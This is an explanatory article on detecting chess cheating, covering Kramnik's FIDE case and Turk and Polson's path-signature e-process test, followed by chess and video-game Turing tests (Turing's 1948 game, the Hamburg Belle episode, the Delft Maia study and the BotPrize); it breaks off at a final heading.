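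Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said he was publishing accurate statistics and asking for investigations, which FIDE and Chess.com had refused to carry out. He also said the experts had misunderstood his method, because he looked for "overperforming streaks" rather than winning streaks. That would answer the objection that a strong player's wins against weak opponents prove little. But he could still search so many players and games that some would show overperforming streaks by chance. The experts also objected to his use of accuracy figures and performance ratings, and Regan and Sonas said he had not disclosed his data and methods.

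A three-member chamber issued its decision on 3 July 2026. It gave Kramnik the benefit of the doubt on whether his statistical method was reliable, holding that the experts' report could not definitively prove otherwise. The experts had worked from fragments of the method, partly because Kramnik refused to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions. The chamber added that scientific truth and legal liability are separate matters, so even a reliable method would not excuse a disciplinary offence.

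A majority of the chamber still found that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, because he had publicly linked named players to cheating using a method that nobody had scientifically validated. The majority wrote that his analysis might have justified a private inquiry, but not public accusations. It also held that repeatedly publishing suspicious figures and inviting readers to draw conclusions can amount to accusing a player of cheating, even without saying so outright.

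The chamber's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that the majority could not fault Kramnik for using an unverified system when the experts had been unable to refute it in their report. His second argument misplaces the burden of proof. Someone who publicly casts doubt on a player's honesty should have evidence that the method works, and the experts' failure to refute it is not such evidence.

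All three members, including Arfa, found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. They noted that the people responsible for other detection systems, including Regan's, don't use them to publish figures about named players. Majorities found him guilty on six more charges and not guilty on three, including harm to players' reputations. The chamber banned him from FIDE competitions and official chess roles for two years, but suspended the second year provided he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. It also ordered twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

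Kramnik appealed to FIDE's appeal chamber on 9 July, according to Kommersant's *Владимир Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию FIDE*. He complained of repeated procedural violations and a lack of impartiality, and said the decision neither clearly identified his alleged offences nor proved them. He also appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Gazeta.Ru's *Крамник сообщил о регистрации апелляции в CAS по вопросу дисквалификации* (2026) reports that, by his account, the court had registered this appeal by 22 July. The court scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to Championat's *Названа дата процедуры рассмотрения апелляции Крамника на решение ФИДЕ об отстранении*.

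## A 2026 test that looks at when good moves occur

Regan's z-score does not account for which positions a player's engine matches came from. In 2026, Turk and Polson proposed a test that examines how a player's accuracy varies with the difficulty of the positions and updates the evidence after every game. So far they have tried it only on simulated players.

### Five positions and three players

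Suppose three players face the same five positions, of which the third is hard and the others are easy. Each player finds the engine's first choice four times and makes one mistake that costs a pawn. The figures are invented:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of a match | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Player A's loss, in pawns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
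| Player B's loss, in pawns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player C's loss, in pawns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three players lose 0.2 pawns per move on average and match the engine on 80% of their moves. The model predicts 3.4 matches, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so all three have a z-score of 0.67. But A failed in the hard position, as most people would, while B and C solved it and then made a mistake in an easy one.

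Turk and Polson prove that, in any game, reassigning the good and bad moves among the same positions cannot change the average loss, the match rate or the z-score. They call a cheat whose totals look honest "information-theoretically invisible" to aggregate statistics.

That is true of the totals, but Regan's model also gives the chance of each outcome. Multiplying the chances of the five outcomes gives a probability of 0.328 for A's pattern and 0.020 for B's or C's, so A's is 16 times as likely. A count that gave extra weight to matches in hard positions would therefore separate A from the other two without any new mathematics. Turk and Polson do not compare their test with such a weighted count, which would have been a fairer comparison than the plain z-score.

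### A game as a path

Turk and Polson treat a game as a path on a graph. They plot a point for each of the player's moves, with the difficulty of the position on the horizontal axis and the quality of the move on the vertical axis, and join the points in order. They measure difficulty by how widely the engine's evaluations of the leading moves differ, and quality as negative centipawn loss, so the best possible quality is zero.

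The path signature is a list of numbers that describes the shape of such a path. The first few give the net change along each axis. The next few include the Lévy area, which is the signed area between the path and the straight line joining its two ends, as *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning* (2016) explains. The test uses only the Lévy areas.

Turk and Polson illustrate the idea with two routes from the point (0,0) to the point (a,b). The first is a straight line, which has an area of zero. The second goes across to (a,0) and then up to (a,b). It and the straight line enclose a right-angled triangle, so its area is ab/2. Both routes have the same net change, so only the area distinguishes them.

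A route that went up first and then across would have an area of −ab/2, so the sign shows which quantity changed first. *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) likewise interprets a positive area to mean that the second quantity typically follows the first.

In the five-position example, A's path runs out to the hard position and back along the same line, so its area is zero. B's mistake comes just before the hard position, which gives a triangle with an area of +1. C's mistake comes just after it, which gives an area of −1.

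### Why honest play should average near zero

For a whole game, let $c_t$ be the difficulty of the position at the player's move $t$ and $q_t$ the quality of the move, both measured from the path's starting point. The area is

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}\,q_t - c_t\,q_{t-1}\right)$$

Turk and Polson assume that an honest player's moves get worse as positions get harder. In the simplest version, $q_t = -c_t$. Each term in the sum is then $-c_{t-1}c_t + c_t c_{t-1}$, which is zero. Real players are less regular, but random variation in quality produces positive areas as often as negative ones, so the average stays near zero for both strong and weak players.

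They assume that an assisted player's good moves come one move after difficulty rises, so $q_t = c_{t-1}$. Each term then becomes $c_{t-1}^2 - c_t c_{t-2}$. Because difficulty changes from move to move, $c_t c_{t-2}$ is on average smaller than $c_{t-1}^2$, so the area tends to be positive.

Real games provide good evidence that difficulty causes errors. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these, so any blunder can be identified with certainty. The study used 24.6 million positions from online games and 880,000 from games between top players. The difficulty of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock.

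But an average area near zero also requires that a hard position has no particular effect on the next move, and honest play does depend on earlier moves. The program in *Otter* (2026) predicts human moves, and its accuracy rises by 5.24 percentage points when it uses the last 20 moves as well as the current position. A player who finds a plan in a difficult position may well play the next few moves accurately, which would give an honest game a positive area. The test would still work, because it compares players with honest games rather than with zero, but assisted play would be harder to distinguish.

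### A score that grows or shrinks with each game

The full test tracks four quantities through a game: the move number, the difficulty, the quality and the running count of engine matches. Each pair of quantities has its own Lévy area, so each game has six. Turk and Polson measure how far a game's six areas lie from the average of a reference set of honest games, allowing for the normal variation among them. They then calculate the game's p-value, which is roughly the share of honest games that are at least as unusual.

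Next they turn the p-value into a factor:

$$f(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

A game with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 has a factor of 0.64, and one with a p-value of 0.01 has a factor of 4.45. The factor exceeds 1 only for about the most unusual sixth of games, and it never falls below 0.5. The investigator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by the factor for each new game. Statisticians call this kind of running score an e-process.

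An honest player's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of $f(p)$ over that range is exactly 1. The running score is therefore like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets in each game that the player is cheating. If the player is honest, the bets are fair, and the gambler neither gains nor loses money on average.

Turk and Polson flag a player when the score reaches 100. Suppose the gambler stops at that point. Fair bets can't raise the average fortune above one coin, but if more than 1% of honest players reached 100, those players alone would bring the average above one. So at most 1% of honest players can ever be flagged.

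This is an example of Ville's inequality. Jean Ville originally described it as a theorem about gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which a gambler making fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling the starting money.

The 1% limit covers the whole time the player is under observation, so an investigator can check the score after every game and stop whenever it reaches 100. With a z-score, the investigator has to correct for the number of checks.

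Turk and Polson follow one simulated cheat through twelve games:

| Game | p-value | Factor | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |
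| 11 | 0.011 | 4.15 | 715.58 |
| 12 | 0.491 | 0.64 | 460.27 |

The score passes 100 after game 10, and the test would stop there. Games 4 and 10 supply almost all of the evidence, since the other ten games together multiply the score by only about 1.5. Both games have a p-value of 1 in 801, the smallest possible with a reference set of 800 games, and each multiplies the score by 17.75. No single game can multiply it by more than that, so a flag needs at least two unusual games.

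### What the simulation found

Turk and Polson gave each simulated game 40 moves by the player under test. The quality of each move followed the equation

$$q_t = -(1-\theta)\,c_t + 1.4\,\theta\,c_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

where $\theta$ is 0 for an honest player and 1 for a fully assisted one. They measured difficulty relative to the average for the game, so changing $\theta$ alters the timing of the good moves but not the average quality. They also kept the match rates similar. After building the reference set from 800 honest games, they simulated 400 matches for each level of help, each match lasting up to 60 games.

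| Level of help | ROC-AUC for one game | Power over 60 games | Median games before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle ($\theta$ = 0.15) | 0.53 | 0.008 | – |
| Mild ($\theta$ = 0.30) | 0.56 | 0.025 | – |
| Moderate ($\theta$ = 0.50) | 0.62 | 0.460 | 27 |
| Blatant ($\theta$ = 0.70) | 0.71 | 0.980 | 14 |

The test flagged none of the 400 honest matches, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.75%, which is within the 1% limit. The test is somewhat stricter than that limit requires, partly because its threshold of 100 has to hold for an unlimited number of games. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold gives the same protection if the investigator fixes a maximum number of games in advance. The reference set probably also makes the test stricter. Its 800 games cannot produce a p-value below 1 in 801, so honest players never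 get the very rare, very large factors that would bring their average up to 1. Turk and Polson measured an average of 0.89.

The test is no use against subtle help. It flags only 0.8% of players who receive such help, which is below its 1% limit for wrongly flagging honest players. Even blatant help is hard to recognise in one game, so the test has to combine evidence from several games.

How quickly the score reaches 100 depends on its typical change per game. An honest player's score typically shrinks by about 25% per game, while a cheat's grows by about 3% with moderate help and 37% with blatant help. At 37% per game, the score should reach 100 in about 15 games, close to the simulated median of 14. At 3%, it should take 158 games. The 46% of moderate cheats whom the test caught within 60 games were therefore those whose scores rose unusually fast, and the median of 27 games applies only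 to them.

Turk and Polson also tested a cheat who took a fixed number of moves from an engine. Over 40 games, the test's power was 0.15 with 8 assisted moves per game, 0.79 with 12 and 1.00 with 20. Much lighter help can still be valuable. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) found that in engine-against-engine games, one assisted move raised the average score from about 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82.

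### What each kind of test misses

Turk and Polson simulated an honest player with roughly Magnus Carlsen's published accuracy to compare their test directly with Regan's z-score. They then reassigned the good and bad moves within each game to create a cheat with the same totals. Both versions had an average loss of 4.27 centipawns, a match rate of 47.2% and a z-score of −1.05.

The z-score could not separate the cheats from honest play and had an ROC-AUC of 0.50, as the proof implies. The order-based test reached 0.75 for single games. Across 40 games, it flagged 61% of the cheats and about one in 300 of the honest matches. A second simulation, with the accuracy of the American grandmaster Awonder Liang, gave nearly the same ROC-AUC and no false flags in 300 matches.

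The results reverse when the cheat gets a little help on every move. In that case, a detector based on match rate and average quality had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00, while the order-based test scored 0.59. Against a cheat made by reassigning moves, the first detector scored 0.49 and the order-based test scored 0.95. Turk and Polson recommend a detector that combines both kinds of evidence, which scored 0.99 against the cheat with help on every move and 0.94 against the cheat with reassigned moves.

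The perfect score is no reason to expect more in real cases, since Regan's match count gave only a weak signal even in the games in which Feller's accomplice later confessed they had cheated. The simulated help was evidently very heavy or very regular.

Turk and Polson also simulated a player with Nakamura's approximate accuracy and a more variable style. The test flagged none of 400 runs of 46 games each, the length of the streak that Kramnik had questioned. In their model, then, a variable style alone doesn't trigger the test. They did not analyse Nakamura's actual games, so this result is not evidence about those games.

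### Limits of the evidence

The most doubtful assumption, built into the equation for $q_t$, is that the simulated cheat's good moves come one move after a hard position. This seems unlikely in practice, since a player who asks an engine about a position normally plays the answer in that same position. If quality rose with difficulty on the same move, so that $q_t = c_t$, the terms in the area formula would cancel as they do for the honest player.

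The five-position example has the same problem. B and C both found the best move in the hard position, but their areas were +1 and −1. The area between difficulty and quality depends on what happens before and after a hard position, and does not show whether the player solved it.

One of the other five areas, the one between match count and difficulty, might help. Because the match count is cumulative, this area grows when matches come in hard positions, with or without a delay. This may partly explain why the test could recognise cheats made by reassigning moves. But in the main simulation, dropping all five extra areas lowered the ROC-AUC for moderate help only from 0.624 to 0.619. Almost all the power in that simulation came from the area that depends on the assumed delay.

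The 1% limit assumes that games are independent, or at least that an honest player's average factor stays at or below 1 whatever happened in earlier games. If one unusual game makes another more likely, the score can grow too fast. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) compares runs of wins and losses in 123 million Lichess games with reshuffled results, and suggests that focus and loss of confidence may explain the long runs. These are runs of results, not of unusual Lévy areas, so they cast doubt on independence only indirectly. Turk and Polson acknowledge the problem and suggest a version of the score that takes past games into account.

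The reference games also have to represent the player's current honest play. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time control could make an innocent player look unusual. The test is particularly prone to this error because it reacts to any departure from the reference games, including a strongly negative area, which their model of cheating doesn't predict.

Turk and Polson also say that organisers could monitor any number of players without a correction. This is misleading because the 1% limit applies to each player separately. Among 10,000 honest players and one cheat, the test could flag 100 honest players. They do advise organisers to account for the number of players when setting the threshold. To make a false flag as rare as a z-score of 4 in honest play, the threshold would have to be about 31,600 instead of 100. At the simulated rate of growth, detecting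 blatant help would then take about 33 games instead of 15.

No independent reply to the paper or test on real games appears to have been published by early October 2026. As a next step, Turk and Polson propose using public game databases and adding games whose assisted moves are known. Such a study could show whether honest games average near zero and whether assisted moves leave the delayed pattern that the simulation assumes.

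## Turing tests played over a chessboard

Turk and Polson's test needs an engine and a set of reference games. Alan Turing's first proposal for telling a machine from a person, made in 1948, used a game of chess and relied on the opponent's judgment instead.

### Turing's game of 1948

Turing proposed the experiment at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was not published until 1968. *Turing's First Imitation Game* quotes the passage, which calls for three people. A and C are "rather poor" chess players. B operates a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing moves that a person works through by hand. C plays against either A or the machine from a separate room, then has to say which it was.

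Turing wanted B to be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that the machine would move fairly fast. He and David Champernowne devised such a set of rules that year, but Turing needed more than half an hour to work out one move, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Turochamp*. A judge would hardly mistake that for a casual player's pace unless A took as long.

Turing most likely chose a poor player as A because the machine was weak too, and a strong human would have given himself away by winning easily. Turing claimed only that the machine would play a "not very bad" game. Turochamp beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner, and lost to a colleague of Turing's in 1952.

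*Turing's First Imitation Game* offers a more ambitious explanation, that a poor player's thinking is closer to the machine's. Strong players recognise familiar positions, while weaker players depend more on searching through possible moves, as the machine does. The psychology is plausible, but nothing in the quoted passage shows that Turing had it in mind.

Turing wrote that C, the judge, "may find it quite difficult to tell" the opponents apart, and called his description a rather idealized form of an experiment he had actually done. He did not say how many games were played or how many guesses were correct. *Turing's First Imitation Game* overstates his account by treating it as a report that C could not distinguish the two.

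### The hidden computer in Hamburg

In August 1980 the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger gave a simultaneous exhibition in Hamburg, playing many opponents at once. One opponent, Dieter Steinwender, had a radio receiver hidden under his hair. Friedel (2011), in *A history of cheating in chess (2)*, describes how he and his colleagues arranged this for a television documentary.

Friedel watched Steinwender's board through binoculars from high above the hall. He phoned each of Pfleger's moves to Ken Thompson in New Jersey, who entered it into his chess computer, Belle. When Pfleger came back to the board, Thompson gave Friedel the computer's current best move, and Friedel radioed it to Steinwender, who played it as naturally as he could. The format hid Belle's speed, since every player in a simultaneous exhibition moves when the grandmaster arrives.

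Pfleger was winning all his games, including this one, until he missed a clear win at move 49 and lost to Belle. When asked on camera whether he had noticed anything unusual, he said no. He was amazed to learn that the computer had played the game he lost, and said that these machines were playing quite well by now.

His failure to notice is weak evidence that Belle played like a person. Nobody had asked him to look for a computer, he had many other games to think about, and he had little reason to expect a machine that could beat him. According to ChessBase's *the pioneers of cheating in chess* (2022), even the large mainframe programs of the time posed no threat to masters.

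A follow-up a few days later was closer to a real test. The organisers sent five games from the exhibition to experts around the world and asked which one the computer had played. Most chess experts guessed wrong, while most computer experts guessed right. Friedel gives no counts, and someone choosing at random would be wrong four times out of five, so the chess experts may have done no worse than chance. The computer experts' success suggests that knowing how programs play helped more than knowing chess.

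Garry Kasparov, then 17, was an exception among the chess experts. He picked out the right game and explained that the other four contained short-term tactical errors that a computer would never make. Belle was examining positions eight half-moves ahead by 1978, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*, so it would have found most short tactics. But Kasparov's clue works only if the program isn't designed to make mistakes.

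### The Delft experiment

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran a much more controlled version at Delft University of Technology. They recruited 24 chess players aged 14 to 59, whose ratings averaged 1564 on the scale Lichess uses for blitz. Each player had eight games, with five minutes on the clock, against four kinds of opponent:

- a human with a rating equivalent to 1136
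- Maia, a neural network trained to predict human moves, in the version trained on players rated around 1100
- Stockfish 16 weakened to skill level 4 out of 20
- Stockfish 16 at full strength

Each of the 24 players met the four opponents in a different order, covering all 24 possible orders, and played each opponent twice. The players always had White and started each game at move 10, from a different quiet and roughly equal position. *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess* (Koerts, 2024), the master's thesis behind the study, explains that strong engines are easy to recognise by their perfect opening theory and weak ones by openings that no decent player would try.

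The opponent, human or not, had to move after about 10 seconds. Average times ranged only from 10.0 seconds for the human to 10.5 for Maia. This steady pace removed a clue that several players had planned to use, since they had said beforehand that engines spend their time differently. It also made the human look less human, because he could no longer recapture a piece at once or stop to think. At this pace, the opponent's five minutes ran out after about 30 moves, so a machine could lose on time in a winning position. Games averaged 17 to 23 moves, so this was probably uncommon.

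Players thought aloud during each game. Afterwards they rated how human-like the moves had been, decided whether the opponent was a human or an engine, and rated their confidence and the opponent's strength. The ratings in this table are averages on scales from 1 to 7, taken from Koerts's thesis:

| Opponent | Judged human, out of 48 games | Human-likeness of moves | Confidence | Perceived strength | Points players scored, out of 48 |
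|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 (71%) | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 36 |
| Maia | 33 (69%) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 32.5 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 (38%) | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 (25%) | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 1 |

Players judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as they did the human opponent. They were wrong about Maia in more than two-thirds of its games and usually right about the human, but they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence was almost useless for telling whether they were right.

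The players also judged the human to be an engine in 14 of his 48 games, which would be a false-positive rate of 29% if they had been looking for cheats. Overall, 115 of the 192 verdicts (60%) were correct. Someone who answered "engine" every time would have scored 75%, because three of the four opponents were engines. The experimenters had told the players only that the proportion might vary, and the players answered "human" in about half the games. Only 35% of the "human" verdicts were right, compared with 85% of the "engine" verdicts.

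### What the players noticed

Players who said that a particular move had revealed the opponent's identity could explain which one and why. Eisma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, summarise 124 of these explanations without telling it who the opponent had been. Players who correctly recognised the human mentioned mistakes and missed tactics. Those who mistook Maia for a human gave similar reasons, such as lost pieces and overlooked checkmates. Those who recognised full-strength Stockfish mentioned sophisticated moves and obvious captures that it had not made.

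Some players called the weakened Stockfish an engine because it missed obvious checkmates, while others called it a human because it missed chances for checkmate. A few thought the human was an engine because they took his simple mistakes for those of a program playing at a low level. A blunder can therefore count as evidence for either answer, depending on how the judge thinks computers play.

The players' expectations differed before the first game. One wrote that engines do not often make "dumb" mistakes, while another expected them to make weird moves that make no sense to a human. A third pointed out that bad engines miss good moves just as people do, which makes them hard to tell apart. One player had no idea how to tell an engine from a human.

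The think-aloud recordings show a clearer difference. Eisma and colleagues counted words such as "strange", "weird" and "illogical" and found the most in games against weakened Stockfish. In a separate analysis, Koerts had a language model sort the players' sentences, running it ten times and averaging the results because its answers varied. Players described the opponent's moves as unexpected or illogical about 6.4 times per game against weakened Stockfish and 3.7 to 4.0 times against each other opponent. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

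But players didn't always conclude that a strange opponent was a computer. They said they suspected an engine 2.6 times per game against weakened Stockfish and 1.9 times against the human, a difference that could easily be chance. Full-strength Stockfish surprised them hardly more than the human did. They may have recognised it mainly because it was beating them so heavily, losing only one point in 48 games.

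The experimenters also tracked the players' eyes. Pupils widened by 11 to 13% after the opponent moved, but neither this widening nor how long players looked at one spot differed reliably between opponents.

### Why random mistakes look strange

Weakened Stockfish's deliberate mistakes can come anywhere, whereas people err more often in difficult positions. Suppose a player makes 30 moves in a game, 24 in easy positions and 6 in hard ones, with these invented error rates:

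| | Error rate, easy positions | Error rate, hard positions | Expected errors, easy | Expected errors, hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Weakened engine | 9.6% | 9.6% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Both make about three errors per game, but the engine makes nearly five times as many in easy positions. An opponent who finds a long combination and then overlooks a checkmate in one move is baffling, because a person who can find the combination would rarely miss the mate.

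In the paper that introduced Maia, McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson provide the best evidence that an engine can match people's results without matching their moves. They took about 500,000 positions from Lichess games at each of nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900, and measured how often each program chose the human's move. They left out opening moves and moves made when the player was short of time.

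Versions of Stockfish limited to searching between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead matched 33 to 41% of human moves. The deeper versions were generally better at predicting players of almost every level, so a shallow search did not resemble a weaker player. The deepest version also matched players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than those rated 1100. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves.

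Maia matched between 46 and 53% of human moves. It uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained it on human games, with a separate version for each of the nine skill levels and 12 million games per version. Each version best predicted the moves of players close to its own level. Letting Maia search ahead before choosing a move made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search makes other engines strong. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, so its advantage extends to the mistakes that the Delft players talked about.

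This supports the explanation for the strange moves only indirectly. The Delft study weakened Stockfish through random errors, while McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited its search and did not ask anyone whether the moves looked human. As the study of swing suggested, a shallow search may miss some of the late-rising moves that people miss. But judging by the overall match rate, this resemblance was evidently not enough for a shallow engine to imitate a weak player well.

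Move prediction has improved since then. The model in *Chessformer* matches 57.1% of human moves, about four points above Maia's best, although the test positions differ. The gain might make little difference to a judge, because the older Maia already passed as human about as often as a real person while matching only about half of human moves. A better program would have little room to raise that pass rate in a repeat of the Delft experiment. Longer games or natural move times would give judges more evidence.

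### Playing strength, 24 players and one human

The biggest weakness of the Delft experiment is that the opponents differed in strength as well as style. By the Elo formula, the players' score of 13.5 out of 48 against weakened Stockfish implies an opponent about 160 rating points stronger than they were, while their 36 out of 48 against the human implies one about 190 points weaker. Weakened Stockfish therefore played roughly 350 points better than the human, although Koerts had chosen its setting to be relatively close to his level.

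A player who assumed that computers win and people lose could have produced much of the pattern in the table without noticing anything about style. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend repeating the experiment with opponents of similar strength. Maia comes in nine versions, so a new experiment could use one closer in strength to the weakened Stockfish. The think-aloud results are better evidence of a difference in style, because full-strength Stockfish was far stronger than the weakened version but surprised the players less.

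Eisma and colleagues' *Supplementary data for the paper 'Turing tests in chess'* (2024) includes the games and the questionnaires. Anyone could use it to check whether players still called weakened Stockfish an engine after beating it. The answer would be tentative, because players won or drew only a minority of the 48 games against it.

Maia and the human nearly tied, and Koerts's test found no significant difference between them, but with 24 players, the true gap could be close to 20 percentage points in either direction on his figures. The experiment is good evidence that Maia passes as human more often than weakened Stockfish at these settings, but it can't establish that Maia is indistinguishable from a person.

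Eisma and colleagues also conclude that stronger players were particularly likely to mistake Maia for a human. The correlation between rating and that mistake was 0.38, just short of statistical significance in a group this small. They suggest that stronger players recognise human-like moves more readily but don't realise that a program can play them. This may well be true, but the data do not establish it.

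The experimenter played all 48 human games himself. These players judged him human 71% of the time, but another person might have scored 55% or 90%. He also knew what the experiment was about and when he was playing his own moves, so he could have chosen more typically human ones, even unintentionally. Several human opponents who didn't know the study's purpose would have provided a more reliable standard for Maia to meet.

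### Human-like mistakes and intelligence

Eisma and colleagues conclude that a Turing test in chess essentially tests whether a computer can produce suboptimal moves like a human's, and not necessarily whether it is intelligent. The second claim is well supported, since full-strength Stockfish is by far the best player of the four and passed least often, while Maia passed easily at the level of a weak club player.

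Turing foresaw the difficulty in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In its sample conversation, the reply to a request to add 34957 and 70764 comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. The paper also discusses an objection to the test, which it illustrates by reversing the game. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so failing to imitate something else is poor evidence of a lack of intelligence.

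Turing's 1948 report also says that intelligence depends partly on the observer's reaction. He thought people are less inclined to see intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. In Delft, though, the least predictable opponent was weakened Stockfish, and players usually called it an engine. A surprising move may make an opponent seem cleverer or more mechanical, so judgments about whether an opponent is human can differ from judgments about whether it is intelligent.

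The claim about mistakes is less certain. Players often mentioned mistakes, but Maia and Stockfish also choose their good moves differently, and the experiment did not vary the mistakes alone. Full-strength Stockfish passed as human in a quarter of its games, and some players who judged it human cited natural, intuitive play. A direct test would take a human's or Maia's games up to each mistake, replace the mistake with a random one that is equally serious, and ask judges about the resulting positions. If the verdicts hardly changed, something in Maia's ordinary good moves would have to explain why it passed.

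## The BotPrize and how its judges rated players

The Delft players usually had about 20 moves to judge an opponent by, but a judge in a shooting game can watch an opponent run, turn, jump and aim many times a minute. Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Perth, Australia, started a contest in 2008 to find out whether a program could still pass for a person in such a game.

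The BotPrize contest used Unreal Tournament 2004, a first-person shooter. Each player sees a three-dimensional world through the eyes of a character and scores points by killing the other characters. A dead character returns at full health after a few seconds. Hingston chose a version in which everyone fights everyone else.

In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) says he wanted to contribute to the study of machine intelligence and push researchers to improve game bots. He thought many bots were either frustratingly good or so predictable that players could exploit them, so he disagreed with a games entrepreneur who had told him that game AI was already "a solved problem". He did not claim that a bot that passed his test would be intelligent.

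Not everyone considered human-like opponents ideal. Steve Polge, the lead programmer at the company that made Unreal Tournament, says in MIT Technology Review's *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009) that humans "can be pretty annoying and obnoxious opponents".

### What the bots could see and do

The human players had a screen, sound, a keyboard and a mouse. The bots received data through an interface called GameBots. At the start of a match, GameBots sent them the coordinates of a network of points on the map, the possible movements between those points, and the position and type of every item. During play, a bot also received a message when it took damage, heard a noise or hit a wall, and when a projectile was coming towards it. While another player was in view, the bot received a message about that player once or twice a second.

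A bot could also request a route between two places or check what an invisible ray would hit. It walked, jumped and fired by sending commands, so it didn't use a mouse.

This arrangement helped the bots shoot accurately but left them with a poor understanding of their surroundings. Hingston imagines a weapon that turns part of the floor into lava. A person would see the lava and avoid it, but GameBots had no message for lava, so a bot would not know it was there.

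Hingston removed some of the help the game normally gives bots, such as hints about good places for an ambush. He also chose an unfamiliar map, switched off chat, and gave all characters the same appearance and random names. Weapons did a fifth of their normal damage, which gave the judges more time to observe an opponent before somebody died.

### One judge, one bot and one human

The 2008 final had five judges, five bots and five human "confederates", all students who played reasonably well. In each ten-minute match, a judge faced one bot and one confederate. Over five rounds, every judge met every bot and every confederate once. The confederates played for a small cash prize and were told to play as they normally would, so they were not trying to help the judges.

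After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale, from 0 for a bot that was not very human-like to 4 for a human. To pass, a player needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston considered this 80% threshold reasonable because a judge could rate both opponents as human, so a real person could in principle convince all five. The sponsor, 2K Australia, offered A$7,000 for a bot that passed and A$2,000 for the most human-like bot if none did.

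No bot passed. The smaller prize went to AMIS, a bot by students at Charles University in Prague, which had an average rating of 2.4 and convinced two judges that it was human. Each of the five confederates had a higher average rating than any of the five bots, but only three confederates passed. The other two convinced two judges each, the same number as AMIS.

The 2009 contest had similar results. Each bot fooled one judge, and every confederate had a higher average rating than any bot.

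### What gave the bots away

In 2008, the judges often commented on movement. Some bots got stuck on walls or in corners, and one always ran in straight lines. Another, called Underdog, kept jumping on the spot instead of dodging sideways because of a bug its programmer had introduced at the last minute. Onlookers nicknamed it "the hoppy bot". Judges also noticed that some bots had perfect accuracy with weapons that hit instantly, and that some failed to dodge or to keep track of the judge.

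Persistence and aggression made players look human. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) lists the clues that judges and confederates mentioned in 2009, including stubbornness and bots that "forgot" about an opponent. The bots may have given up on opponents but stuck with failing plans, while people tend to do the opposite, which would explain how bots could seem both forgetful and stubborn.

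People were also better than bots at adapting. In 2009 Hingston altered some weapons without telling the competitors how. One altered weapon froze its victim to the floor for 30 seconds, which was useful only if the shooter noticed and switched to a normal weapon. Human players did this easily. A judge in 2008 had discovered a similar test, a trick for evading bots on that particular map. The human players worked out what he was doing and countered it.

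Predictability and skill were less reliable clues. One judge doubted that a confederate who "ran in perfect circles around me" was human, and another thought a confederate was too fast and perfect. Several designers had made their bots miss on purpose or act at random, and Hingston found that this often worked.

David Fogel, the only judge who was not a keen player, decided that one bot could not be human because he had beaten it. He was right, but he based his judgment on how well it played, as some of the Delft players may have done.

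The contest software probably caused at least one mistake. A judge made himself invisible and concluded that an opponent who kept following him must be a bot. The opponent was human and could probably still see the judge's name above the invisible character.

This is thin evidence about what makes a player look human, because there were only five judges. Hingston describes an earlier study in which John Laird and John Duchi used video recordings of a different shooting game. They found that aim and decision time affected how human a player looked but aggression did not, although their results were also only indicative.

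### The judging gun

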